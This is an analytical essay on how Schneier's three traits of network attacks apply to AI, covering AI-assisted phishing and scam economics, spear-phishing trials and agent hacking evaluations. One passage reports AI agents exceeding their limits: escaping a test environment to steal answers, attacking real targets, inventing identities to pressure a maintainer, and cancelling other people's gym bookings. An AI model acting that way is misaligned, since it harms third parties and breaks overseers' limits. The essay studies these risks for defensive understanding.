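# Schneier's three traits of digital attacks (automation, action at a distance, technique propagation) applied to AI

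## What Schneier argued in 2000 and how he carried it over to AI

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer who writes about computer security for general readers. In *Secrets and Lies* (2000), he named three characteristics of the Internet that distinguish network attacks from crimes committed in person. Automation means computers can repeat an attack so cheaply that even tiny success rates become profitable. Action at a distance means an attacker can reach any connected target from anywhere, often from another jurisdiction. Technique propagation means that once a skilled person has built an attack, unskilled people can copy and use it.

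Much of the current worry about AI and crime rests on the same reasoning. If a language model can write a convincing fraudulent email or find a way into a company's network, attacks become cheaper and more people can carry them out. Schneier has made this case himself in several essays since 2021, and his argument changed as he applied it to AI.

### The argument of "Digital Threats"

The three traits come from the book's second chapter, "Digital Threats", which begins by arguing that people commit theft, extortion, vandalism and fraud online for the same reasons they do offline. The bank robber Willie Sutton robbed banks because that was where the money was. By 2000 banks were moving billions of dollars a day by changing numbers in databases, while the average physical bank robbery brought in a little over $1,500, so Schneier expected criminals to follow the money onto the network. He wrote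 that they had not yet attacked Internet payment systems in large numbers because there was not much to steal there. Although the crimes were familiar, he expected attacks to become more common, more widespread, harder to prosecute and more damaging.

Schneier illustrates automation with two examples. A counterfeiter who discovers how to mint perfect nickels worries nobody, because he can't make enough of them to be worth his time, but a computer could mint a million electronic nickels, worth $50,000, while he sleeps. Similarly, a pickpocket couldn't live on a trick that works once in 100,000 tries, but a computer can keep trying. Schneier guesses that it would succeed a couple of dozen times a day, which implies about 2.4 million tries a day, or 28 a second.

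An attack is profitable when the average takings per attempt exceed the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more attempt once the tools exist. If a success brings in $100 and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, each attempt earns a tenth of a cent on average. That is too little for a pickpocket, but it can be enough for an automated attack. For fraudulent email, the success rate is the click-through rate (the share of recipients who click the link) multiplied by the conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker). If one message in 100 gets a click and one click in 1,000 leads to a payment, the success rate is again one in 100,000.

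Automation also helps an attacker choose whom to attack. Schneier imagines a marketer looking for rich, stamp-collecting penguin lovers from the made-up country of Elbonia. Finding them on foot is hopeless, but a computer can easily match income data, birth records, newsgroup posts and book purchases. He treated this as a privacy problem, and it later became a large part of the argument about AI.

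Schneier illustrates action at a distance by comparing a warehouse in Buffalo, whose builder has to worry about criminals who would consider driving there, with a computer on the Internet, whose owner has to worry about all the criminals in the world. His real example is Citibank. In his account, a 29-year-old in St Petersburg made $12 million in 1995 by breaking into the bank's computers, and although Citibank recovered most of the money, it had trouble extraditing him. The legal difficulties matter as much as the reach, because states define crimes within their own borders, and a gang with enough money can look for a country with poor computer-crime laws, police who take bribes and no extradition treaties. Schneier concedes that prosecutors can also choose where to bring a case. In 1994 a Tennessee court convicted the operators of a California bulletin board over pictures that were acceptable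 in California, because someone in Tennessee had dialled in and downloaded them.

Schneier returns to counterfeiting to explain technique propagation. He writes that after the revolution, Iran used printing presses the United States had sold to the Shah to make near-perfect $100 bills. The US Treasury calculated the most those presses could print in a year and decided it was too little to threaten the money supply. That reasoning holds whoever ran the presses. A program for counterfeiting electronic money would have no comparable limit, because it could be copied. Its author could post it on a website, 1,000 first-time counterfeiters might have it by morning and 100,000 within a week, and the currency could collapse in that week. These figures are for effect (a page or so later, an attack on an Internet credit card system reaches half a million people in 24 hours), but the difference between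 printing bills and copying a file does not depend on them.

Some of this was already happening in 2000. Dozens of websites offered viruses and kits for making them, and Schneier wrote that the people who knocked major websites offline early that year had only needed to know how to download and run a script.

Schneier wrote that any one of the traits is bad and that "the three together are horrifying". He doesn't spell out why, but his examples suggest that each trait removes a limit on the others. Buffalo had about 290,000 inhabitants in 2000, so an automated version of the one-in-100,000 scam, confined to the city, would find about three victims. On the Internet it can reach far more people, but if only one person operates it, police can end it by catching him. Once he has published the program, arresting him achieves very little, because the people now running it may live in a dozen countries.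 Total damage is roughly the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the success rate, times the loss per success. Automation raises the number of attempts, action at a distance supplies enough targets for them, and propagation increases the number of attackers.

Schneier concluded that banks and shops could no longer rely on waiting for a new fraud to appear and then adding a check against it, as they always had. He imagined a security adviser, faced with an attack that spreads in a day, telling a chief executive that the company could accept every transaction, including the fraudulent ones, or none at all. The dollar did not collapse and shops still take cards, so the chapter is a better guide to how the old limits on crime disappear than to how much damage follows.

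In his review of the book that October, *Bruce Schneier's Secrets and Lies*, Udell (2000) thought technique propagation was perhaps the most disturbing factor. He blamed many if not most attacks on "script kiddies", a derisive name for attackers who run tools written by others without understanding them. He also noted that the same factors help defenders, since one clever person can find a fix and share it with everyone.

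### From class breaks to AI hackers

In December 2016 the website Edge asked its contributors which scientific concept more people ought to know. In *Class Breaks* (2016), Schneier chose the class break, a concept from computer security. An exploit is a program or method that attacks a system through a flaw, called a vulnerability. Because millions of people run identical copies of the same software, one exploit may work against every system of a kind, which is a class break. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a key card that opens all of them. If he publishes his software, anyone else can do the same. Schneier names automation and action at a distance in the essay. He also describes technique propagation, though not by name, when he explains that the person who works out an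 attack can pass the ability on to people who lack the skill.

Automation works differently in a class break. Stealing nickels and picking pockets depend on an enormous number of tries, each with a tiny gain or a tiny chance of success. The hotel key card attack works nearly every time, and the damage depends on how many doors share the design. Schneier compares the two patterns to insurance risks. Burglaries and house fires strike scattered homes, while a flood strikes the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Insurers can cope with either, but attackers, unlike floods, study the defences.

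Schneier takes up AI in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), a long essay for Harvard's Belfer Center. The three traits do not appear there as a set. He instead describes speed, scale and scope as the ways hacking accelerates once an activity moves onto computers. High-frequency trading illustrates speed, since it is ordinary trading at a superhuman pace. Scale is the size that computerised systems can reach, and with it the size of the hacks. Scope is the spread of computers into everything, so that a new trick may apply to cars, elections or tax. Speed and scale together cover most of what he had meant by automation. Scope concerns the variety of systems open to attack, not their distance from the attacker, and technique propagation has no counterpart in the list.

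In the essay, Schneier expected most AI hacks to be "perpetrated by the powerful against us", because rich people and companies would own the AI. Software vulnerabilities were the one area where he predicted AI would benefit government, criminal and hobbyist hackers alike.

His passage on phishing stays closest to the book. Phishing is the sending of deceptive messages to get people to hand over money or passwords. Most of these messages are generic, and filters easily mark them as spam. The ones that cost companies large sums are tailored to one person, such as a note in the chief executive's name asking someone in the finance department for a particular wire transfer. Security specialists call this spear phishing. Tailoring takes labour, which Schneier expected AI to take over. AI could then combine some of the personal approach of old confidence tricks with some of the reach of bulk advertising.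 He and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan have since applied the point about labour to the work of running scams.

In 2021 he still thought that entirely autonomous attacks were years away. A program called Mayhem had come last in a hacking contest against human teams in 2016, and he guessed that AI would routinely beat the humans in less than a decade. In October 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents were already hacking computers. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. Part of their evidence came from legitimate testing, including a government-sponsored contest that August in which seven teams' systems together found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time.

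Adkins and her co-authors list four dimensions: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* had already reported sophistication with the other three when Schneier's book *A Hacker's Mind* came out. Adkins and colleagues argue that an agent need not beat a good human hacker at everything, because excelling on one dimension is enough to make it useful. They expected the most skilled people to keep an edge for the time being, but wrote that for everyone else AI can turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities", which is the same idea as Schneier's technique propagation.

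Schneier restated that trait most fully in June 2026, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*. For most of history, he writes, skill and ability were the same thing, and computers separated them. In 1998 seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the Internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but whatever ability they had came from their skill. Script kiddies then had ability without skill, limited by the tools they could find. He argues that AI widens those limits to include breaking into networks, stealing data and deploying ransomware with very little direction.

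Schneier expects people to pass AI models around "like script kiddie hacker tools". Developers can build refusals into the systems they run and report suspicious users, but they cannot do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. He also claims that smaller open models, especially in groups, are just as good as those of the leading companies. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, only on open models catching up after some delay. Experiments would have to measure how long safeguards delay attackers in the meantime.

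In these essays Schneier reuses his reasoning from 2000 much more than the three-part formula. He discusses the economics of automation in all of them, and returns to propagation in 2025 and 2026 using new terms. He mostly leaves out distance, presumably because the Internet had long since put every target within reach and AI could add little.

Other writers on AI also seem to have used Schneier's reasoning without his formula. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 forecasting report, comes closest. It observes that generic phishing makes money despite very low success rates because of its scale, and that attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving a few of them well. The report predicted that AI would ease this trade-off. It also predicted that attacks would become harder to attribute, which overlaps with what Schneier had written about distance.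 *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (2023) takes up propagation. The researchers built a system in which a language model guided tests of a network's defences, and the model came up with configurations more complex than those script kiddies use. They concluded that low-skilled attackers would get through somewhat stronger defences until the defenders caught up. But the people they thought could build such a system for crime were "actors with programming expertise".

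### What a copied script could not do

A script does only what its author wrote, so every copy fails at once when the vendor repairs the flaw or security software learns to recognise the tool. Schneier's 2000 chapter passed over this weakness, which language models do not have to the same degree. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes agents that, once inside a system, work out which of the victim's files are valuable, fit their next actions to that victim and change approach when they meet a security measure. Defences that look for the known marks of earlier attacks cope badly with this. The paper also forecasts that agents will reduce the marginal cost of a customised attack. In Schneier's original examples, the cheap attacks were identical, and customising them would have brought the labour back. If the forecast is right, a person who downloads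 a capable model will be able to work out new attacks as well as copy somebody else's.

Schneier's June 2026 essay adds that any doctor knows how to poison someone untraceably and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He thinks this is because their long training instils a moral code along with the skill. People who get the ability from a machine don't go through that training, so they don't absorb its moral code, and they often belong to no professional community whose norms might restrain them.

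He offers no evidence for this beyond the rarity itself, which could also be explained by doctors having careers to lose and few people wanting to poison anyone. The claim also fits medicine better than hacking. Many hackers learned outside any profession, and the man in St Petersburg who broke into Citibank was skilled. A weaker version of the claim still holds. When an attack takes years of study, few people can carry it out and fewer still will want to. If the study is no longer needed, more people can carry it out, regardless of any effect on their morals.

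Schneier departs furthest from the book when he discusses attacks that nobody asked for. In *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world*, a November essay based on a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, Schneier (2026) distinguishes people who hack AI systems, people who use AI to hack other systems, and AI systems that hack on their own without any malice. He considers the third kind the strangest and potentially the most destabilising. He defines a hack broadly as something that a system permits but that its designers neither expected nor wanted, so a tax loophole counts as well as a software flaw. In one example, a researcher trained a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier argues that instructions always leave something out, and that a machine may not fill the gaps from context as people do.

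He had used the same vacuum cleaner example in 2021, with the same warning that an AI might hack a system inadvertently and nobody would find out. His examples then came mostly from simulations, and he called this a science-fiction problem, though not a stupid one. By 2026 he had real incidents to cite. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, recount how OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in July, and the model broke out of its isolated environment and into another company to steal the answers. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live Internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst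 case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

These were hacking tests, so someone had asked for hacking, though not of those targets. An everyday case from August is closer to what Schneier had warned about. According to Schneier and Raghavan, an agent assigned to book a place in a full gym class worked out how to cancel other people's reservations.

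"Digital Threats" does not account for that agent. Schneier reasoned there from motive, arguing that future crime would resemble past crime because criminals would want the same things. Much of his discussion of distance concerns extradition and prosecution, which also presuppose a person who meant to break in. However, in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) objects to headlines about AI "going rogue" because they deflect responsibility from whoever wrote the prompt, often the AI companies themselves. That may settle whom to blame for the cancelled reservations, but it does not make someone who wanted to go to the gym an attacker.

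## What economic theory says about cheaper attacks

### The three traits in one formula

Schneier doesn't put his argument into algebra, but a simple formula makes it easier to follow:

profit = N(s × v − c) − F

N is the number of attempts, s the chance that an attempt pays, v the payoff when it does, c the marginal cost of an attempt, and F the fixed cost of building the attack. Automation lowers c. Action at a distance raises N by putting more targets within reach. Technique propagation lets anyone who copies the attack avoid most of F.

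Some invented figures show how the terms interact. The scam described earlier brings in $100 once in 100,000 tries, or a tenth of a cent per message. Suppose each message costs a hundredth of a cent to send and the program cost $2,000 to build. Sent to the 290,000 people of Buffalo, the scam makes $261 after sending costs, so its author loses most of the $2,000. Sent to ten million people, it makes $9,000 after sending costs. The author is left with $7,000, while someone who copied the program keeps all $9,000. If each message cost a fifth of a cent to send, the scam would lose money at any scale.

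Suppose a criminal spends half an hour researching one person and writing to them, values his time at $20 an hour, and gets $1,000 from one target in 200. Each attempt costs $10 and earns $5 on average, so he loses more money with each message he sends. A model that does the same work for five cents of computing makes the attempts profitable, even if it is much less persuasive.

| Attack (all figures invented) | Average takings per attempt | Cost per attempt | Profit per attempt |
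|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | $0.001 | $0.0001 | $0.0009 |
| Message tailored by a person | $5.00 | $10.00 | −$5.00 |
| Message tailored by a model | $5.00 | $0.05 | $4.95 |
| Same, but a tenth as persuasive | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.45 |

Even the clumsy model earns 500 times as much per message as the generic scam. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI phishing earns anything like this.

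### Why attackers had to choose between reach and tailoring

Before language models existed, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why most people never face a tailored attack. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he separated scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from attacks that take effort for each victim. According to his later paper *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack but doubles the cost of any other kind. Spam and viruses are scalable by this test, while spear phishing and guessing a password from the name of someone's dog are not.

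Herley told the conference where he presented the 2010 paper that when an attack scales, "you attack everyone as often as possible", according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so he needs victims who are worth much more than average and whom he can recognise. Such people are scarce. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. Everyone else is safe from the targeted attacker, however careless they are. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, returns to the example of the dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

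Some attacks are scalable only at first. In the Nigerian email scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and later asks for money to release it. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but somebody has to keep up a long correspondence with each person who replies. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley treats the people who reply and then back out as the scammer's false positives. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 100 people reply, that each correspondence takes $10 of labour, and that one person finally pays $500. The scammer has spent $1,000 to get $500. If he writes an email so absurd that 95 of the others never reply, he spends only $50 to get the same $500.

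Herley explains the absurd stories as a way of doing this filtering. He found that 51% of the emails in one online collection named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named a different West African country. A more plausible story would draw more replies, including more from people who would pay, but the extra correspondence would cost more than the additional victims brought in.

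In Herley's model, a fraction d of the population would pay, each payer yields a net gain G, and each failed attempt costs C. Attacking everyone is profitable only when d is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of people would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Otherwise the attacker must rank people by how promising they look and decide how far down the list to go. In one example, the attacker ranks a payer above a non-payer 90% of the time, and a success earns nine times what a failure costs. When one person in ten would pay, he profits most by going far enough down the list to reach 82% of the payers. When one in 100 would pay, he profits most by reaching only 34% of them, so a tenfold drop in payers means about 24 times fewer victims.

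By the same equations, if cheap labour cuts the cost of an attempt tenfold in the second case, the attacker's best plan is again to target about 80% of the payers. This would also mean targeting about 17% of the people who would never pay, up from 1.3%.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* pointed out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Many Nigerian emails might come from beginners who copy a familiar format and mostly fail, while a few better scammers use other stories. The format would then be a case of technique propagation, and its wording would have no clever purpose. Answering replies would take labour in either case.

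### What language models could make profitable

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's argument to language models. ChatGPT was a few months old, and computer science students everywhere were testing whether it wrote better phishing emails than people did. Schneier and Raghavan thought these tests missed the real risk, because the work of persuading the people who reply limits scams more than writing the first email does. That work can take weeks or months when the criminal has to win someone's trust before taking their savings. They expected models to take it over, letting one person with a laptop run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, in any language. A model's habit of confidently making things up, a fault in most uses, would help it keep a story going.

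If a model could handle each of the 100 correspondences in the invented example for ten cents, answering them all would cost $10. The scammer would no longer need an absurd email, and could reach people who would have paid but were put off by it. That is why Schneier and Raghavan expected the pool of victims to grow along with the number of attempts.

Their essay is a forecast and contains no measurements. It assumes that a model can sustain a deception until the victim pays, which is harder than writing a good first message. They also mention that criminal gangs in Asia kidnap or indenture thousands of people to run scams. Those gangs already pay very little for labour, so they have less to save than a scammer working alone.

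Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, extend the argument from conversation to extortion. They value an attack much like the formula above, as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. Ransomware gangs, which encrypt victims' files and demand payment to restore them, treat all victims alike because reading a million people's files would be too expensive. But many victims have backups and would pay more to keep something private than to recover their files. A model could read everything on a stolen computer and tailor the demand to its owner.

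The researchers tested this on a public archive of half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Cheap models found about twice as many passwords as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms, but cost $60 to $100 to run instead of $1.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive model, worked out from one man's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague. Running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, which is a lot to spend on a stranger who may have no secret or may refuse to pay.

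Rarely used software posed a similar problem. Studying a program with a few hundred users takes much of the work of studying a popular one, for a fraction of the victims. Carlini and colleagues had a model look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54, of which 19 were real and three serious, for $270 in computing. That is $90 per serious flaw, or at least nine cents per user of the extension, not counting the time the researchers spent checking all 54 by hand. Herley cites a market in which criminals sold access to infected computers for $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. Even those prices would leave little to pay for the checking, and a flaw in an extension usually gives an attacker less than access to a whole computer.

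Carlini and colleagues concluded that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but that this wouldn't last. They cited the research group Epoch AI as finding that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years. Epoch AI gives that range per year, which makes their case stronger, though it warns that the fastest falls are recent and may not continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites lower estimates, from work that found the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23 on another.

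Prices have kept falling since then. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The model that searched the browser extensions had cost $3 per million. At that ratio the $270 search would now cost about $18, if Luna did it equally well.

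Attackers may not get the full benefit of falling token prices. Phillips reported in October that token prices had tumbled (*The AI boom has a new complication*, 2026), but a month later that token prices and the cost of renting AI chips had moved in opposite directions during the year (*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026). Criminals who avoid a developer's monitoring by running an open-weight model on rented chips pay the rental price. Even so, the cost of computing is a much weaker reason to doubt that these attacks are practical than it was in May 2025.

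### Why cheaper attacks may not bring in more money

The thief still has to turn access into cash. Herley pointed out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief with stolen passwords therefore needs money mules, people who receive a transfer, often without knowing where it came from, and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the thief's income, and using a machine to steal ten times as many passwords doesn't increase it. Herley thought this explained reports that stolen credentials sold for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts they opened.

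This limit matters less when victims send the money themselves. Carlini and colleagues note that Bitcoin changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier. A victim who pays an extortionist or a romance scammer in cryptocurrency makes the transfer that would otherwise need a mule. Language models would also save the most labour in extortion and long confidence tricks. Criminals still have to launder what they receive, and nothing in the argument about language models implies that laundering would become cheaper.

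Attackers also compete with each other. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compared phishing to fishing in waters open to everyone. Phishers steal from a limited pool of money that refills slowly. As their total effort grows, the amount they steal rises to a peak and then falls, because they are depleting the pool. No one can keep newcomers out, so people keep joining until the average phisher earns only what he could earn elsewhere. If a new tool halves the cost of phishing, the first users profit for a while, then others adopt it and the average return falls to the new, lower cost. Total losses can even fall as phishing gets easier. Herley put the average phisher's income in the hundreds of dollars a year, according to Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*.

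Schneier knew of this argument long before he wrote about AI. In *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (2012), he quoted with interest an essay that called cybercrime "a relentless, low-profit struggle for the majority". The essay acknowledged that criminals can work from thousands of miles away, download everything they need and get by with little training. These advantages are close to his own reasons for alarm in 2000, but if everyone has them, nobody earns much from them.

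The result about falling losses holds only if phishers are already past the peak. Before the peak, cheaper phishing increases the amount stolen. AI may also enlarge the pool by deceiving people who would have ignored the old scams and by victimizing people who were previously too expensive to study. Whether total losses rise or fall, the number of attacks goes up, and they harm recipients even when the senders earn nothing.

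Victims also adapt. Herley and Florêncio account for this by letting each stolen dollar remove more than one dollar from the pool, because people who have lost money guard the rest more carefully. In the Nigerian paper, Herley suggests adding false victims, as some people already do by answering scammers for sport to waste their time. In his model, a tenfold drop in the share of real victims can cut the number the scammer finds by a factor of 1,000 or more. This works because the scammer's time is expensive. False victims do far less damage if a chatbot can hold the scammer's side of the conversation for a few cents.

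### What defenders gain from the same traits

As Udell noted, the three traits also help defenders, because a software company pays only once for a fix that it can send to customers anywhere. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Schneier argues that AI could give defenders the advantage. An attacker can use a flaw until somebody fixes it, but a defender who finds it first can "deny it to attackers forever". In the formula, a patch reduces the chance of success to zero on every computer that installs it, and attackers have to pay F again to find another way in. If both sides search with similar tools, the easy flaws should gradually disappear and the remaining ones should cost more to find.

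Schneier calls this an optimistic view and lists five unknowns that could undermine it. One is how quickly AI can produce reliable patches and how quickly customers will install them. He is less confident in AI's ability to patch flaws than to find them, because patching takes more testing and a better understanding of the whole system. Large organisations also delay updates for fear of breaking something, and attackers can keep exploiting the flaw in the meantime. AI might shorten the delay by testing patches on a replica of the customer's system.

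Older devices are harder to protect. Many Internet-connected cameras and appliances, and some equipment in power grids and chemical plants, run software that no security team maintains, and some of that software cannot be updated. When an attacker finds a flaw in it, the defender has no patch to install. As a fallback, Schneier proposes an AI system that blocks attacks before they reach the device, which he considers useful but less of a change than automatic patching.

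He is also unsure how well AI can find flaws in commercial software without the source code, how much better it will get at writing secure code, how many flaws remain and how subtle they are, and whether attackers can manipulate defenders' AI systems. He expects that AI will soon be able to find flaws without source code, which would expose commercial products as well as open-source ones.

An attacker can also spread the cost of one discovery over many companies' systems, while fixing a shared flaw may need all the companies to cooperate. Schneier hopes defenders will share information and AI will make software more varied by writing programs on demand for a single user, which he calls instant software. Herley's model supports him on variety. In one example, dividing the vulnerable people among 20 different weaknesses, instead of having them all share one, cuts the number of victims by a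 factor of 17. But the model keeps the cost of an attack fixed, and Carlini and colleagues expect AI to make software with few users cheaper to attack. Schneier's better argument for instant software is that outsiders usually can't get a copy of the code to study, whereas they can with a browser extension.

None of this helps much against fraud, because a software patch can't stop a person from answering a scammer's message. Schneier expects attackers who run out of software flaws to target people instead. He can imagine AI agents that watch users' behaviour for signs of an attack, but writes that he isn't sure how to think about that contest between attackers and defenders.

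## What controlled experiments show about cost, skill and copying

### A phishing trial with four kinds of email

In 2024 Schneier and five colleagues tested whether a language model could automate the kind of tailored attack that Herley had considered too laborious to use on most people. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, whom they had recruited around universities by offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected "targeted marketing emails". The emails linked to a harmless survey.

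The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. In the first group, which received an ordinary spam message, 12% clicked the link. In the second, which received an email the researchers wrote using their knowledge of persuasion, 54% clicked. For the third group, a tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email based on it. Nobody checked these emails before they were sent, and 54% of the group clicked. For the fourth group, two researchers checked the tool's work and corrected it where they saw fit, and 56% clicked. The tool found the right person and enough accurate information in 88% of cases.

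Each group had about 25 people, so those percentages come to 3, 13, 14 and 14 clicks. That is enough data to show that the tailored emails beat the spam, but not that the model was as good as an expert, because the 95% confidence interval for the automated emails runs from about 35% to 71%. A formatting mistake also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, so the mistake may have raised the experts' score, although the difference could easily be chance.

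*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) describes an earlier trial by some of the same researchers. Among 112 people, the click-through rate was 74% for emails by experts, 37% for emails by GPT-4 and 62% for a combination. AI seems to have caught up since, but the GPT-4 emails made general offers, such as a gift card for Harvard students, and used no research on the recipients. The later result may be due as much to that research as to the better model. The experts' rate was 20 points lower in the second trial, so the audience and the particular email matter a great deal.

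### From clicks to profit

Heiding and colleagues estimated what the clicks would earn using a model close to the formula in the previous section, but with the phisher's time added as a cost. In their middle case, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, each payment is worth $136, and the phisher could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour.

An expert email then brings in 0.542 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.73, and costs one cent to send. An automated email brings in $1.72 and costs five cents, four of them for the model. The researchers allow 30 minutes for each expert email and one minute for each automated one. After sending costs, two expert emails an hour earn $3.44, which is $1.19 more than the wage, while sixty automated emails earn about $100, or $98 more than the wage.

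| Email | Click-through rate | Earnings per email after direct costs | Minutes per email | Hourly profit above the wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 11.5% | $0.36 | 15 | −$0.80 |
| Written by experts | 54.2% | $1.72 | 30 | $1.20 |
| Automated AI | 53.8% | $1.67 | 1 | $98.00 |

Adding a person to check the AI's emails reduces the hourly profit to about $40, because the few extra clicks earn less than the person's time costs.

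Nearly all of the difference between $1.20 and $98 comes from the time the model assumes for each email, and that assumption favors AI. The model allows half an hour for every expert email, although the researchers sent one text to the whole expert group. Dividing the half hour among the 24 recipients gives 75 seconds each and raises the expert's profit to about $80 an hour. The researchers reply that one text worked only because everyone was at a university, and that a larger and more varied group would need many different texts. They also timed themselves doing the tool's work by hand for four people, which took 34 minutes per person. Half an hour is therefore a reasonable estimate for a fully tailored email, but the experts in the trial didn't send any.

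The $98 also leaves out the cost of building the tool, which the researchers put at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. In the middle case, each automated email earns $1.63 after all other costs, including the phisher's minute, so the tool pays for itself after 9,878 targets. That number falls to 2,832 if 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment and rises to 45,860 if 0.6% do. Heiding and colleagues write that AI already beats expert phishing in groups of around 5,000, but at the global wage the crossover is above 15,000 by their own figures. Somebody who copied a finished tool would make money from the first few emails. The researchers withheld their code to prevent this kind of misuse.

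The three conversion rates come from legitimate marketing, where 0.6% is the figure for real estate and 7.9% for food and drink. Nobody knows how well these rates apply to fraud. Volunteers in the trial lost nothing by clicking, while a real victim still has to type in a password or send money, and may become suspicious first. At the lowest rate, even a phisher using the automated tool would earn $11 an hour less than in an ordinary job at the average American wage.

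The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as the researchers acknowledge. If each click needed ten minutes of a person's attention, the automated phisher's profit would fall from $98 an hour to about $13, because more than half the emails produce a click. Schneier and Raghavan expected chatbots to take over this labour, but the trial did not test whether they can.

The trial's results are also hard to generalize. Its participants had signed up for emails from a research project, so they may have been readier to click than employees at work. But the models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do the research and writing better. The trial is much better evidence that tailoring has become cheap than that tailored phishing earns $98 an hour.

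### Whether models can catch the emails

The researchers also tested the models as phishing filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how suspicious 381 emails were, 363 of them phishing and 18 legitimate. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. It caught every tailored phishing email, whether a person or a model had written it, and the ten it missed were all everyday phishing emails. GPT-4o did much worse, catching only 15% of the AI-written emails that had gone to the volunteers.

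Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that a filter rarely raises false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 18 right. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all email is phishing. At that rate, even a filter with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 20 legitimate messages in every 1,000 emails, along with at most ten phishing ones.

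Screening 1,000 emails with a newer model costs $3 to $9, or less than a cent each, compared with the five cents an attacker spends on one phishing email. But the defender has to check every email, so if one in 100 is phishing, screening costs 34 to 89 cents per phishing email received. Heiding and colleagues calculate that this can still be worthwhile, depending on the model and on how often a click leads to a loss.

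### What agents can do in test networks

Other experiments test whether an agent can break into a computer system, rather than persuade a person as in the phishing trial. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 flaws in websites they had built. It exploited 11 of them within five tries each. A run cost about $4, or $9.81 per success once failed runs were counted. The researchers estimated that a human analyst would cost roughly $80, based on their own experience of a few of the hacks. The eight open-weight models they tried exploited none of the flaws.

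The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now tests AI models on whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network that no model had solved before.

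This may not have been cheaper than hiring someone. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley calculated from AISI's first Mythos results that a human expert would still do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably.

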